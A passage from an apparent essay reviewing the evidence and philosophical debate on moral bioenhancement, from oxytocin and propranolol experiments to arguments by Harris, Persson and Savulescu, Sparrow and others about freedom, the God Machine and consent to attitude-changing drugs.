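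In the last two experiments the men decided whether to sacrifice one person to save a group. On placebo the person's name made no difference. On oxytocin they were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name, but no more willing to sacrifice someone with a German or Arab name. Most of the bias therefore came from favouring insiders, and only a little from hostility to outsiders. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology* reviews De Dreu's experiments with economic games, which showed the same pattern.

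Other findings fit badly with this. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites one experiment in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both groups. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) describes larger donations after a dose among people with harder childhoods. When a drug's effect varies with so many details, some of the variation is probably real and some is probably noise.

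The replication record on oxytocin and trust gives good reason to suspect that the reported effects are noise. Discover's *More doubts over the oxytocin and trust theory* describes a 2010 experiment in which oxytocin had an enormous effect on trust, which disappeared when Lane and colleagues repeated the experiment. Unlike in the repeats, the experimenters in the original knew who had received the hormone and may have unintentionally treated those people differently.

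Larger studies followed. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, who describe their work in *Oxytocin and Trust*, registered their plan in advance and gave 24 international units of oxytocin to half of 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. They found no general effect on trust. Kroll, Schruers and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, then tested 211 more people, pooled the results with data on 321 from Declerck's study, and again found no increase. An equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is too small to matter in practice, was inconclusive on their own data, but on the pooled data it indicated that any effect was too small for most laboratories to study.

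The newest result is more favourable. For *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues recruited only people who scored low on a trust questionnaire, and again registered their prediction in advance. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* gives the figures from the version published in August 2026. Among 359 distrustful men, those on oxytocin handed over about 15% more money than those on placebo. When the researchers added data from an earlier study, for a total of 578 men, the increase was almost 17%.

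This conflicts with Kroll and colleagues, who found no sign that oxytocin's effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with. The studies may disagree only because they recruited different people, since a broader sample contains fewer very distrustful people and may miss an effect confined to them. But Vogt and colleagues also found that the effect was no stronger in the most distrustful men than in the mildly distrustful, which is odd if the effect depends on distrust. The claim that oxytocin makes people in general more trusting now looks false, but there is decent support for an effect in distrustful men. Researchers outside the original group should test that effect, and include women.

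### Brain stimulation and psychedelics

Experiments that stimulated the brain from outside the skull have had similarly narrow effects. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a region behind the ear that helps people work out what others are thinking. Their volunteers then judged failed attempts at harm more leniently, as if the attacker's intention mattered less, a change few people would call an improvement. Daria Knoch and colleagues had disrupted part of the right prefrontal cortex in 2006 and found that people accepted more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, even though they still said the offers were unfair.

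Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, mentions more hopeful uses, including reducing impulsiveness in psychopaths and improving self-control. These would be indirect enhancements, because a person with more self-control still has to decide how to use it.

Psychedelics are different because their reported effects can outlast the drug by months. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported that openness, a personality trait covering imagination and curiosity, had increased in volunteers who had a mystical experience on psilocybin. It was still higher more than a year later. By then everyone in the study had taken psilocybin, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. In 2021 Christopher Timmermann and colleagues reported that people surveyed before and after psychedelic ceremonies had moved away from the belief that reality is purely physical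 and towards the view that mind is everywhere in nature. Most of these shifts lasted at least six months. People who sign up for such ceremonies may be hoping for a change of outlook, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the drug from those of the setting.

These changes are larger than any in the citalopram experiments, but neither is clearly moral. An open-minded person may become kinder or take an interest in a cult. Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, collect reports of greater patience, compassion and social concern after psychedelics. They also note growing worries that the drugs make people suggestible, and so easier for an unscrupulous therapist or charismatic leader to exploit. If so, the change might depend partly on who was with the person when they took the drug.

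Streicher and colleagues wrote a protocol for a scoping review, which surveys a literature without trying to reach a verdict. They plan to cover ethical arguments for and against adults voluntarily using psychedelics to become morally better. They will also include arguments about MDMA and ketamine, which work differently, and examine how carefully ethicists use the science. They will exclude papers that only describe the drugs' effects or deal mainly with medical treatment. The finished review will not show whether psychedelics make anyone morally better.

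### From a laboratory task to a person's values

None of the drug experiments directly measured what people care about for its own sake. Suppose a woman would shock a stranger for 44p on placebo but wants 73p on citalopram. She may care more about the stranger, or the drug may have made her warier of anything unpleasant, which would also explain why she now wants more money to shock herself. Crockett and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, partly because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, and citalopram weakened that tendency.

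Better evidence of a change in values would be a shift that lasted after the drug wore off and appeared in situations unlike the original task, including some where acting on it required a sacrifice. The person would also give it as a reason when explaining her choices. The psychedelic studies provide better evidence of persistence than the others, but they rely on self-reports. Knoch's experiment shows why it matters to check more than one of these signs, since her volunteers changed what they did without changing their opinion of the offers.

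The judge, though, might welcome this gap between behaviour and values, because he wants his rulings to match the values he already has. A drug that quietened an automatic reaction without changing his stated views would be roughly what he asked for. But nobody has shown that propranolol would change his rulings. Terbeck and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the effect lasts with regular use and appears outside the laboratory.

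The experiments also show that a drug can seem to improve people morally on one measure but have a doubtful effect on another. Almost everyone would approve when citalopram makes people give a stranger fewer shocks. Its effect on moral dilemmas is more controversial, because it makes people less willing to harm one person even when that would save more. *Normal Human Variation* recounts that John Harris has objected to this effect for that reason, though a Kantian might see it as an improvement. In the ultimatum game, accepting an unfair offer is kind to the person who made it, but it also leaves them unpunished.

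This is partly because these drugs act on very general processes, such as how strongly people react to an unpleasant prospect, and the same change can affect behavior differently in different tasks. Levodopa made people treat strangers slightly worse in the shock experiment. Yet when Gross and colleagues gave volunteers methylphenidate, another drug that affects dopamine, they helped more in a task where helping was risky. If citalopram made the judge reluctant to cause harm, he might give everyone shorter sentences, and the difference between his black and white defendants could stay the same.

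Propranolol also affects how people respond to moral dilemmas. In *Noradrenaline effects on social behaviour, intergroup relations, and moral decisions*, Terbeck, Savulescu and colleagues (2016) report that among 40 people given the drug or a placebo, those on propranolol were more likely to reject harming one person to save others. The judge who wanted to lose an aversion to one group of people might therefore also become slightly more opposed to such trade-offs. Under the most personal test of disclosure, his doctor should tell him this.

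### A disclosure for the judge's pill

Propranolol is the only one of these drugs that a doctor could plausibly offer the judge for his particular problem. An accurate disclosure could read like this:

Propranolol, which doctors usually prescribe for high blood pressure or anxiety, has been tested for its effects on racial bias and moral judgment. In two small experiments, a single 40 mg dose lowered white volunteers' scores on a computer test of automatic racial associations, but it did not change how warmly they said they felt towards black people. The second result was weaker than the first, and much the same team ran both experiments. In another experiment, the drug made people more opposed to harming one person to save several. Nobody has shown that it makes a judge's rulings fairer, and a better score on the test might make no difference to how a judge treats defendants. Nobody knows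 whether the effect on test scores would last with regular use, or whether months of use would change what a person cares about.

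## Whether moral enhancement takes away the freedom to do wrong

Suppose a better drug than propranolol made the judge's rulings fair, and worked so well that he could no longer bring himself to rule unfairly. John Harris would say that the judge had lost the "freedom to fall", meaning the freedom to do wrong. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris 2010) takes the idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". God could have made Adam unable to sin, but then Adam would not have been free.

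### Harris's objection

Harris makes much of his case through quotations from Milton and the novelist William Golding, and he never sets it out in steps. It seems to run as follows:

1. A person acts virtuously only if he chooses to do good.
2. He cannot choose to do good unless he is also free to do wrong.
3. An intervention that makes it impossible to do wrong takes that freedom away.
4. Moral bioenhancement makes it impossible to do wrong.
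5. So people who have undergone it do not act virtuously, even when they do good.
6. The freedom they lose is worth more than the protection other people gain.

Harris does not make this objection to laws and moral teaching, because they give people reasons not to do wrong but leave them able to do it.

On the last step, he says he would not wish to give up freedom to survive, though he admits he might lack the courage to choose freedom. People can reasonably risk their own lives for freedom, but someone who releases a plague also kills people who never agreed to the risk, and those people lose their freedom too.

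Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt. It was a fair reading of Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper, in which they called for enhancement powerful enough to ensure that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction. But the pill that Douglas imagined only weakens an emotion, and Smith could still behave badly after taking it. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* makes a similar point about stimulation from outside the skull, which is likely to change some moral decisions but not others. Diéguez and Véliz (2017), in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, report that Harris later claimed only that enhancement would remove "some significant measure" of freedom, and accepted that certain kinds of enhancement would leave room for freedom.

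Douglas thinks Milton's line is no objection to enhancement. If "sufficient to have stood" means that people's motives are already good enough, it is false, and Harris himself says that people are bad at acting on what they know to be right. If it means that people are capable of acting well, a drug might still help them do so more often.

Harris's wording also doesn't distinguish between several possible losses. Enhanced people might lose the option of committing some wrongs. They might lose some of their moral reasoning because, as Harris stressed in later papers, a drug can change an attitude without giving the person any reason to change it. Or their good deeds might lose their worth, since Harris sees "no virtue in doing what you must". A person can suffer one of these losses without another. For example, a prisoner in a locked cell cannot rob a bank, but he can reason about robbery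 as well as he ever could.

### The God Machine

No known drug makes murder strictly impossible, so Persson and Savulescu imagined a machine that would, in *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012). They defend the idea against Harris in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016).

The God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them within nanoseconds, without anyone noticing. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft. Persson and Savulescu limit it this way because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

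Savulescu and Persson do not call the machine a moral enhancement, since it does not improve people's motives. They use it to ask how much the freedom to do wrong is worth when something removes it. Most people never come close to murder, so the machine never intervenes with them, and they behave well for the same reasons as before. A would-be murderer does lose some freedom. But the law already forbids him to kill, and in a passage that Specker and colleagues quote, Savulescu and Persson say that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss. They also cite Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes a couple's cruelty to their small daughter and asks why anyone should learn about good and evil if it requires such suffering.

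Harris objects that the machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from cheating on their taxes, and that whatever a torturer learns by torturing is not worth what he does to the victim.

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that Persson and Savulescu have changed their position. They used to want enhancement that would ensure nobody caused a catastrophe, and now they talk mostly about improving people's motivation. The criticism is fair because a drug that only improves motives may leave the rare attacker free to attack, and a machine that reliably stops him is, by Persson and Savulescu's own account, not a moral enhancement.

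Harris also denies that a freedom has to be in use before someone can lose it. He gives several examples:

- A government secretly cancels your passport, and you never try to travel.
- A seriously ill woman keeps enough painkillers to end her life if she needs to. Someone swaps them for sugar pills, and she dies naturally without ever reaching for them.
- The God Machine wipes out Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he never has occasion to speak it again.

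Harris says that the person in each case has lost something without knowing it. That seems right, and it shows that the machine takes something even from people who never trigger it. But these people were entitled to keep the passport, the pills and the Italian, whereas nobody is entitled to murder, so the examples give little support to the claim that the lost freedom was valuable.

Harris also worries that a machine able to recognise grave wrongs would have to think for itself. It might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for future children to have neither. Persson and Savulescu could reply that their machine works correctly by definition. That would answer the objection within the thought experiment, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to build such a machine.

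### Jones, Black and the locked room

Harris's second premise is close to the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a counterexample, which Diéguez and Véliz retell. Jones decides to shoot Smith (these are not Douglas's characters). Black also wants Smith dead but fears that Jones will lose his nerve, so he secretly sets up a way to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones hesitates. Jones shoots Smith without hesitating, and Black never has to intervene.

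The argument from this story goes in four steps:

1. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, because Black would have made him do it.
2. Black did nothing, so he is no part of the explanation of why Jones fired.
3. Jones therefore fired for exactly the reasons he would have had if Black had never existed, and in that case everyone would hold him responsible.
4. So Jones is responsible, although he could not have done otherwise.

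Persson and Savulescu reverse the story by imagining someone with a mechanism in her brain that would force her to make the right decision if she were about to make a wrong one. She makes the right decision by herself and the mechanism is never triggered, so she seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else.

Harris replies with John Locke's case of a man who stays in a room because he is enjoying a conversation, unaware that someone has locked the door. Locke says the man stays voluntarily but isn't at liberty to leave. Persson and Savulescu respond that if the man could have tried the handle and freely chose not to, he stays freely whether or not the door is locked. Both sides seem to be right, because the man can stay freely even though he is not free to leave. Frankfurt's example gives a good answer to the complaint that good deeds lose their worth when bad ones are impossible, but people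 under the God Machine have still lost an option.

Frankfurt's critics often point out that Jones keeps one small alternative, since he could have hesitated, and then the shooting would have been Black's doing. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, describes a view on which this alternative is enough for responsibility, which requires control only over whether the act is your own. But that view doesn't help Harris either. A woman living under the God Machine could start to decide on murder and leave the machine to stop her, so when she refrains by herself, the restraint is her own.

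Harris also argues that anyone who rejects the principle must reject the rule that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu deny this. They could say that the God Machine blocks only grave wrongs, so everyone under it can still do what they ought to do. That reply works for their machine, but it is harder to apply to Jones. If he ought not to have fired, the rule implies that he could have refrained, and Black had made sure that he couldn't. It may be easier to explain why people deserve praise for good acts they couldn't have avoided than why they deserve blame for bad ones.

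Harris has also said that he is talking about liberty, not praise, which is puzzling from someone who thinks virtue is at stake. Pugh suggests reading him as a kind of Aristotelian, for whom a flourishing life consists of virtuous activity and people are fully responsible only if their choices affect what happens. Under the God Machine, the potential victim survives whatever anyone decides, so the decision does not affect the outcome.

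That standard looks too strict. Suppose a lifeguard rescues a child while a colleague stands ready to do it if she doesn't. The child would have lived either way, but she still saved him. Pugh adds that murderers and thieves take away the friends, health and money that other people need to flourish. Someone who cares about flourishing might therefore welcome the machine.

### People who would never do it

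In an earlier reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu gave an argument that doesn't depend on Frankfurt. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, then an enhanced person whose brain chemistry leads him to do right can be as free as a naturally good person. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no drug can fully determine them either, and enhancement will never be completely effective. The second half of the argument is weaker than the first, because a drug might greatly narrow someone's freedom without removing it completely.

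Diéguez and Véliz compare the enhanced person with a well-brought-up one. Aristotle's virtuous man does the right thing without being tempted to do otherwise, and few people would say he is less free than a criminal. Homicide in Europe has fallen greatly over the centuries as schooling, living standards and laws have improved, but it would be odd to say that Europeans are less free because fewer of them kill.

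Diéguez and Véliz also imagine a woman, Jane, who has one dollar to spend in a one-dollar shop. In one world the shop sells ninety-nine things, and in another it also sells rat poison. Jane has no rats and buys chocolate either way. They conclude that she is no less free when the shop doesn't sell the poison.

The shop is a less convincing example than the virtuous man. Jane doesn't want the poison today, but she might need it for rats next month, and Harris's passport holder had no immediate use for his passport either. The comparison with good upbringing also overlooks the difference between being unwilling and being unable. A decent man may find it unthinkable to stab a stranger, but he could still do it if he came to want to, whereas the God Machine would prevent him. A pill that improves a person's motives, as Douglas's does, leaves him as able to do wrong as the decent man, so Harris's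 complaint about lost options applies much better to the machine than to the pill.

Diéguez and Véliz think enhancement might even give people more options. A woman whose rival is making her life impossible may see only two ways out, leaving town or killing him. If she hated and feared him less, she might think of making amends or talking him round. Whether a particular drug would have this effect is an empirical question. A drug that calmed her down without helping her think might leave her with only the option of leaving town.

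The philosopher David DeGrazia agrees that enhancement need not threaten freedom, but he warns against overrating freedom. He says, in a passage quoted by Specker and colleagues, that moral behaviour is extremely important regardless of how free it is. For example, a starving child needs food whether or not the donor gives it freely.

### Little Alex

Hauskeller (2017), in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, defends the freedom to do wrong using Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex, a violent teenager, is given an aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards he becomes sick whenever he starts to form a violent intention, and he can't carry it out. The prison chaplain wonders whether a man who chooses evil might be better than a man who has good forced on him. Hauskeller admits that it sounds strange to prefer a world with evil to one without it,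 but he argues that the bad can sometimes be better than the good.

Alex may be a poor test of this. Pugh points out that the technique leaves him able to choose violence and prevents him only from acting on the choice. His motives are as bad as ever, so the technique is not a moral enhancement on Douglas's definition. A technique that stopped him from wanting to hurt people would be a better test and less horrible to read about. The novel also gives readers other reasons to pity Alex. He signs up to get out of prison, nobody tells him what the treatment involves, and it ruins the music he loves.

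In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, Danaher (2018) doubts that enhancement undermines moral freedom. He also thinks that freedom is probably not good in itself and is more likely an "axiological catalyst", meaning that it affects how good or bad other things are.

Suppose, for illustration, that a kind act is worth 10 and a cruel act −10 when the person has no control over what he does. If freedom is a separate good worth 5, then a free act of kindness is worth 15 and a free act of cruelty −5. A torturer's freedom would then make his torture less bad, which is hard to believe. If freedom instead multiplies the value of an act by one and a half, free kindness is still worth 15, but free cruelty is worth −15, so giving Alex his freedom back makes his next assault worse.

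Hauskeller could answer that the value of freedom lies in living among people who run their own lives, rather than in single acts. That would explain why a world with some evil might be worth having. It would also shift attention from what Alex can do to what other people have done to him.

### Power over the enhanced

Two people can have the same options and still differ in how much power others have over them. Sparrow thinks Persson and Savulescu overlook this. When a teacher tells a child that stealing is wrong, the child can in principle ask why, and the teacher owes her an answer. A doctor can alter a patient's motives with a drug without giving any such answer. Sparrow concludes that education treats the person as an equal, whereas biomedical manipulation treats him as an object, even if both leave his brain in the same state.

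Sparrow takes his account of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that being free means not being dominated by anyone. Pettit's example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he wanted. Sparrow argues that the God Machine likewise dominates even law-abiding people. It steps in only to prevent grave wrongs, but the power that lets it change a murderer's mind could also change anyone's mind about anything.

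This objection is stronger than the one about lost options because it applies even if nobody cares about the freedom to murder. People lose their protection against whoever controls the machine.

Harris also compared the machine to slavery. Persson and Savulescu prefer to compare it to a social contract, under which people accept laws that restrict them a little, and they suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine. Review would make the machine's power less like a slave master's, because people could check it. But they add that some acts should be permanently forbidden and others permanently permitted, and that the machine would stop members of the assembly who were about to change either list. Permanently permitting some acts would protect citizens from a government that wanted to control more of their lives. Yet the machine would enforce this by altering the minds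 of their elected representatives, and whoever drew up the lists would have more power than the assembly.

Pugh raises a problem for people who oppose moral enhancement on the grounds of freedom. After studies suggested that the shade Baker-Miller pink made people less aggressive, a naval correctional unit painted its holding cells with it, and violent confrontations fell. Nobody reasoned with the prisoners or asked for their consent, but few people think that painting the cells wronged them. According to Neil Levy's parity principle, interventions on the brain deserve the same moral judgment as changes to someone's surroundings, unless their benefits and drawbacks differ.

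Critics of enhancement then face a dilemma. If the freedom at stake is too valuable to give up even to prevent serious harm, they seem to have to condemn the use of pink paint to calm prisoners. If it is less valuable than that, preventing serious harm may sometimes matter more. The argument from domination can avoid at least part of this dilemma because power comes in degrees. A guard with pink paint can calm a prisoner a little while he is in the cell, whereas an official with the God Machine can change what the prisoner wants for the rest of his life.

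### Giving up an option by choice

Pugh limits his discussion to enhancement without consent, because he expects objections about freedom to be stronger in that case. Sparrow likewise says that his argument doesn't apply to people who enhance themselves. He compares them to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. At worst, Sparrow says, an earlier self tyrannises over a later one, and people have a right, within limits, to do that to themselves.

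People bind themselves in smaller ways all the time. A man who promises to lend a friend his car on Saturday gives up the right to drive it that day, though he can still break the promise and the friend can release him from it. A gambler who asks a casino to ban him for a year goes further, because the doorman will turn him away even if he changes his mind. Ulysses could not free himself until his crew untied him. Each of them freely chooses to have fewer options for a while. Giving up those options also helps him get what he wants. If backing out had stayed easy, the friend couldn't have relied on the car and the gambler couldn't have kept his savings.

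Consent therefore considerably weakens Harris's complaint about virtue. A father who is afraid he will hit his children might choose a treatment that makes him unable to. He may deserve no credit for restraint on any particular evening, but he deserves credit for choosing the treatment. People similarly blame a drunk driver for drinking, even if he was too drunk to steer.

But a free decision to begin doesn't guarantee freedom later. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* suggests that, because the decision to enhance would be free, a person's later choices would stay free even if his preferences shifted. People also freely start smoking, and many then struggle to quit. Consent doesn't necessarily prevent domination either. If the father's treatment is an implant that a company can reprogram remotely, the company could make changes far beyond the one he agreed to. He would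 need to be able to have the implant removed, or at least to know that someone independent was supervising the company.

Hauskeller asks why a chosen enhancement should trouble anyone, given that people also shape their own characters until they can no longer do certain things. He finds the difference hard to define, but suspects that it has to do with time. Someone who spends ten years learning to control his temper can change his mind at any stage, which a single operation doesn't allow. This is a good reason to worry about operations, but it doesn't apply to every drug. If the judge took propranolol, he could reconsider before each dose, provided the drug left him able to want to stop.

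Irreversibility would matter little if a person gave up only the ability to murder, since he would hardly ever have a good reason to want it back. The God Machine is imagined to be that selective, but drugs act on emotions, and Harris doubts that any drug could weaken only the bad ones. He points out that a strong aversion to someone who tortures the people we love is part of a decent moral outlook. If the father permanently lost his capacity for rage, he might also be slow to defend the same children from a stranger, an option he had not knowingly given up. Before he agreed to a permanent treatment, he would need good evidence about what else it would weaken, and experiments that follow volunteers for a few hours after one dose can't provide it.

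## Whether changing attitudes without reasoning defeats consent

Harris and Sparrow both object that a drug can change a person's attitudes without giving them any reason to change. Philosophers call this bypassing, because the change does not involve the person's own reasoning. Some think it is a problem even when the person has agreed to it.

### Direct and indirect enhancement

In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer (2015) classifies enhancements by what their designers intend. A direct enhancement is meant to bring someone's beliefs, motives or actions into line with those the designers think correct. An indirect enhancement is meant to make people reach correct beliefs, motives or actions more reliably, without specifying what those are. A drug meant to make people generous would be direct, while one meant to help them spot contradictions in their own views would be indirect,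 even though both act on brain chemistry.

Schaefer's argument against large programmes of direct enhancement comes mostly from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Enhancers make moral mistakes like everyone else, and societies correct such mistakes because some people dissent. A programme that makes everyone share the enhancers' view leaves no dissenters who might notice that the view is wrong. Persson and Savulescu would reply that preventing a catastrophe matters more. Schaefer answers with Mill's example of Marcus Aurelius, a wise emperor who persecuted Christians because he thought society would fall apart without a shared doctrine.

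People also debate less when nobody disagrees, and Schaefer thinks working out a moral view is good for a person whatever the result. He also worries about whose will is at work. If Alex punches Ben because she dislikes him, the punch is hers in a way it would not be if Carlos had compelled her with a mind-control device. Schaefer suggests that holding a belief because of reasons is best, holding it by natural chance is less good, and holding it because someone else decided you should is worst.

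Improving people's reasoning largely avoids these problems, because the enhancer does not choose the conclusions and may end up disagreeing with them. Schaefer would start by improving people's logic, clarifying their concepts and weakening their tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. He would also reduce weakness of will, so that people more often do what they think best. This can backfire when their judgment is wrong. Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to hand over Jim, a runaway slave, and does the right thing only because his will is weak. Schaefer replies that such cases are unusual, and that considered judgments are generally more reliable than the impulses that override them.

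Schaefer admits that nobody could check whether an indirect programme had made people morally better. To do so, the enhancers would have to apply their own moral views, which would make the programme direct. They could test only whether people were reasoning better.

Schaefer thinks people may use direct means on themselves because their own considered judgment comes first. He says this would still be acceptable if a great many people did it, but that seems too quick. If nine in ten people freely took the same empathy drug, society would lose most of its less empathetic dissenters, just as it would if a government had forced them to take it. Each person's consent addresses the concern about whose will is behind the change, but it doesn't prevent the loss of disagreement.

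### Two cases that blur the line

Kudlek describes a proposal by Brian Earp and colleagues to give drugs a "facilitating, rather than determining" role in a longer process of moral learning. Suppose a man with a violent temper takes a drug that keeps him calm enough to discuss his outbursts with a therapist. On Schaefer's definition, the treatment is indirect if the therapist wants him to think more clearly and leaves the conclusions to him. It is direct if she picked the drug because calm patients tend to adopt her opinions. The dose and the conversation could be the same in both cases, and he can't see her intentions.

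Knowing whether the drug leaves him able to tell good advice from bad would be more useful to him. If it makes him suggestible, as some researchers fear psychedelics do, he might accept whatever she told him. The sessions would then look like reasoning but involve little of it.

The judge's pill is also hard to classify. Schaefer counts the removal of cognitive biases as indirect moral enhancement, but he treats a programme against racism as direct. The judge's aversion is both a particular motive that the doctor is trying to weaken and a bias that distorts how the judge weighs evidence. Douglas contrasts a drug that gives someone a powerful desire to donate to charity, which might restrict his freedom, with one that removes an emotional bias, which seems to increase it. If the judge's pill worked, it would be of the second kind. Its only effect would be to end an aversion he had already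 decided he shouldn't feel, and he would still have to judge for himself whether a defendant was guilty.

### Choosing for reasons and changing through reasons

The judge can have excellent reasons for taking a pill that does not work through reasons. Whether he reasoned about the decision and whether the pill engages his reasoning are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations:

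| | The change works through reasons | The change bypasses reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **The person decides for reasons** | A woman who keeps losing her temper compares several treatments and chooses talking therapy. | The judge studies the evidence about the pill, thinks it over for a month and takes it. |
| **The person does not decide for reasons** | A reckless driver wanders into a talk by a crash victim, and it convinces him to slow down. | A student swallows an empathy drug at a party because someone dares him to. |

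The student's consent is poor by any standard. The driver never agreed to let anyone change his values, yet the speaker has not wronged him. Persuasion seldom needs permission in advance because it works only if the listener finds the reasons convincing. The judge has no such protection once he swallows the pill, so whether the change is justified depends much more on his earlier decision to take it.

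When Harris answered Douglas, he didn't separate whether a person chooses a method for reasons from whether the method itself works through reasoning. Douglas had pointed out that a philanderer who avoids certain bars is also managing his emotions without improving his beliefs. Harris replied that the man's strategy involves "cognitive mediation", since he understands what he is doing and chose it for reasons. Pugh objects that the man reasons only in deciding to use the method. If someone else secretly kept him away from the bars, the method would work in the same way without any reasoning on his part. A judge who takes a pill after careful thought has reasoned as much as the philanderer, so Harris can't use cognitive mediation to approve of one and condemn the other.

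Methods that use words can bypass reasoning too. Elizabeth Shaw, a legal scholar at Aberdeen, gives hypnosis and subliminal messages as examples. She also imagines falsely telling a weak-willed woman that she has taken a pill for self-control. The woman then exerts more self-control because she believes it, but the lie gives her no good reason to change.

### The willing but passive patient

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that biologically altering people's moral emotions takes away some of their say in who they become, even when they consent. On Lara's account, autonomous people identify with their values after thinking about them, and have enough resolve to act on them. Forced enhancement plainly denies a person any say in who he becomes, but Lara argues that a drug makes even a willing patient a "passive recipient". In therapy, he could think about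 each change as it happened and accept it, resist it or leave.

"Silencing" is a strong word when someone has just been asked and has said yes. The complaint makes more sense if it is about what happens afterwards, when his attitudes are changed without anyone consulting him again. Like Hauskeller's worry about time, this complaint matters less for a daily pill than for an operation.

Savulescu and Persson imagine a pill that gives a selfish person a clearer view of other people but leaves him to deliberate for himself. Lara shares Harris's doubt that any real drug could be so precise, and would prefer to enhance people with a virtual assistant that questions them as Socrates did. But if a pill that precise would leave autonomy intact, then bypassing a person's reasoning does not in itself deprive them of a say.

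In *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?*, Focquaert and Schermer (2015) offer a more moderate version of the worry. They distinguish active interventions, which need the person's own psychological effort, from passive ones, which work without it. Most methods fall on a scale between the two. Talking therapy is near the active end and deep brain stimulation near the passive end. Neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and practise changing it, is somewhere in the middle.

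Focquaert and Schermer give the example of a woman in therapy for anger who begins to feel that it threatens her spontaneity. She can stop going, or she can work on her temper and resist the other changes. A brain implant would not need her cooperation, and it might change her in ways she didn't notice, so that she came to accept traits she would once have rejected.

Yet they don't think passivity makes consent worthless. They allow passive methods if the person chooses them freely and the clinicians take precautions. Beforehand, the clinicians should warn her that her character may change and that other people may notice before she does. Afterwards, the clinicians should point out changes she has missed and help her decide what she thinks of them.

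### Why the route might not matter

Douglas compares racial aversion with a fear of spiders. Therapists can reduce the fear by exposing a patient to increasingly spider-like things, even if she keeps her false beliefs about how dangerous spiders are. Nobody would say her consent was void because the therapist didn't reason with her. But she has to sit through the sessions, so Focquaert and Schermer could call the treatment active. A tranquilliser for a nervous flyer bypasses reasoning more completely, and consent to it also seems valid, but the drug wears off by the evening and doesn't change her values.

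Levy's parity principle, which Pugh used against critics of enhancement, generalises the point. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy argues that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. He relies on the idea that mental states can extend beyond the skull, for example into a notebook that a forgetful person uses to remember things. Tampering with her notebook might then be as serious as tampering with her brain. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of the principle that depends on this idea.

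The weaker version, which makes an exception for ethically relevant differences, resolves very few disputes, because people can disagree about which differences are relevant. For example, Focquaert and Schermer adopt the principle and argue that passivity is a relevant difference.

In a seminar on cognitive enhancement, Levy defends a bolder claim, that the means are morally irrelevant and only the effects on the person matter. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel had objected that direct interventions leave people with less control over the resulting states. But a loss of control is itself an effect on the person, so Levy could take it into account. A better test of his claim is a case in which a pill and a conversation would leave the judge in the same state, equally able to reconsider. Levy would treat the two as morally equivalent. Schaefer would object to the pill if someone else had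 imposed it, but he would have much less reason to object if the judge had chosen it himself.

Simon Gaus criticizes the contrast between active and passive means in a comment titled *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement: it's either rare or worthless*. A person can choose to withdraw from an intervention only if they know it is happening. Children whose parents set them a good example usually don't know that anyone is improving them. If active participation requires this awareness, most traditional moral education is passive. If it doesn't, participation gives people no real power to refuse.

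Focquaert and Schermer accept that participants must be aware, but deny that good moral education is passive. Gaus seems right about small children. His argument matters less for the judge, who would be choosing between a pill and something like therapy, and Gaus concedes that therapy may be an exception.

Gaus's other argument also applies to the judge. Focquaert and Schermer favor gradual treatments because the person can decide at each stage whether to continue. But by the third month, the judge's decision may be partly a result of the treatment. Gaus says that if the judge decides about the whole course in advance, at least none of his decision comes from the changes he is deciding about. Later decisions are better informed but less independent, and the same is true of therapy.

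Bublitz, commenting on the same article, thinks control matters more than activity. A film about refugees may change passive viewers' opinions of immigration, whereas someone on LSD may spend hours examining her altered thoughts. Doctors can switch off a brain stimulator in minutes, but nobody can undo a course of psychotherapy. On this view, a passive treatment is acceptable if the person receiving it controls it, and the danger comes when someone else does. Focquaert and Schermer largely agree.

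### What people think of pills and video games

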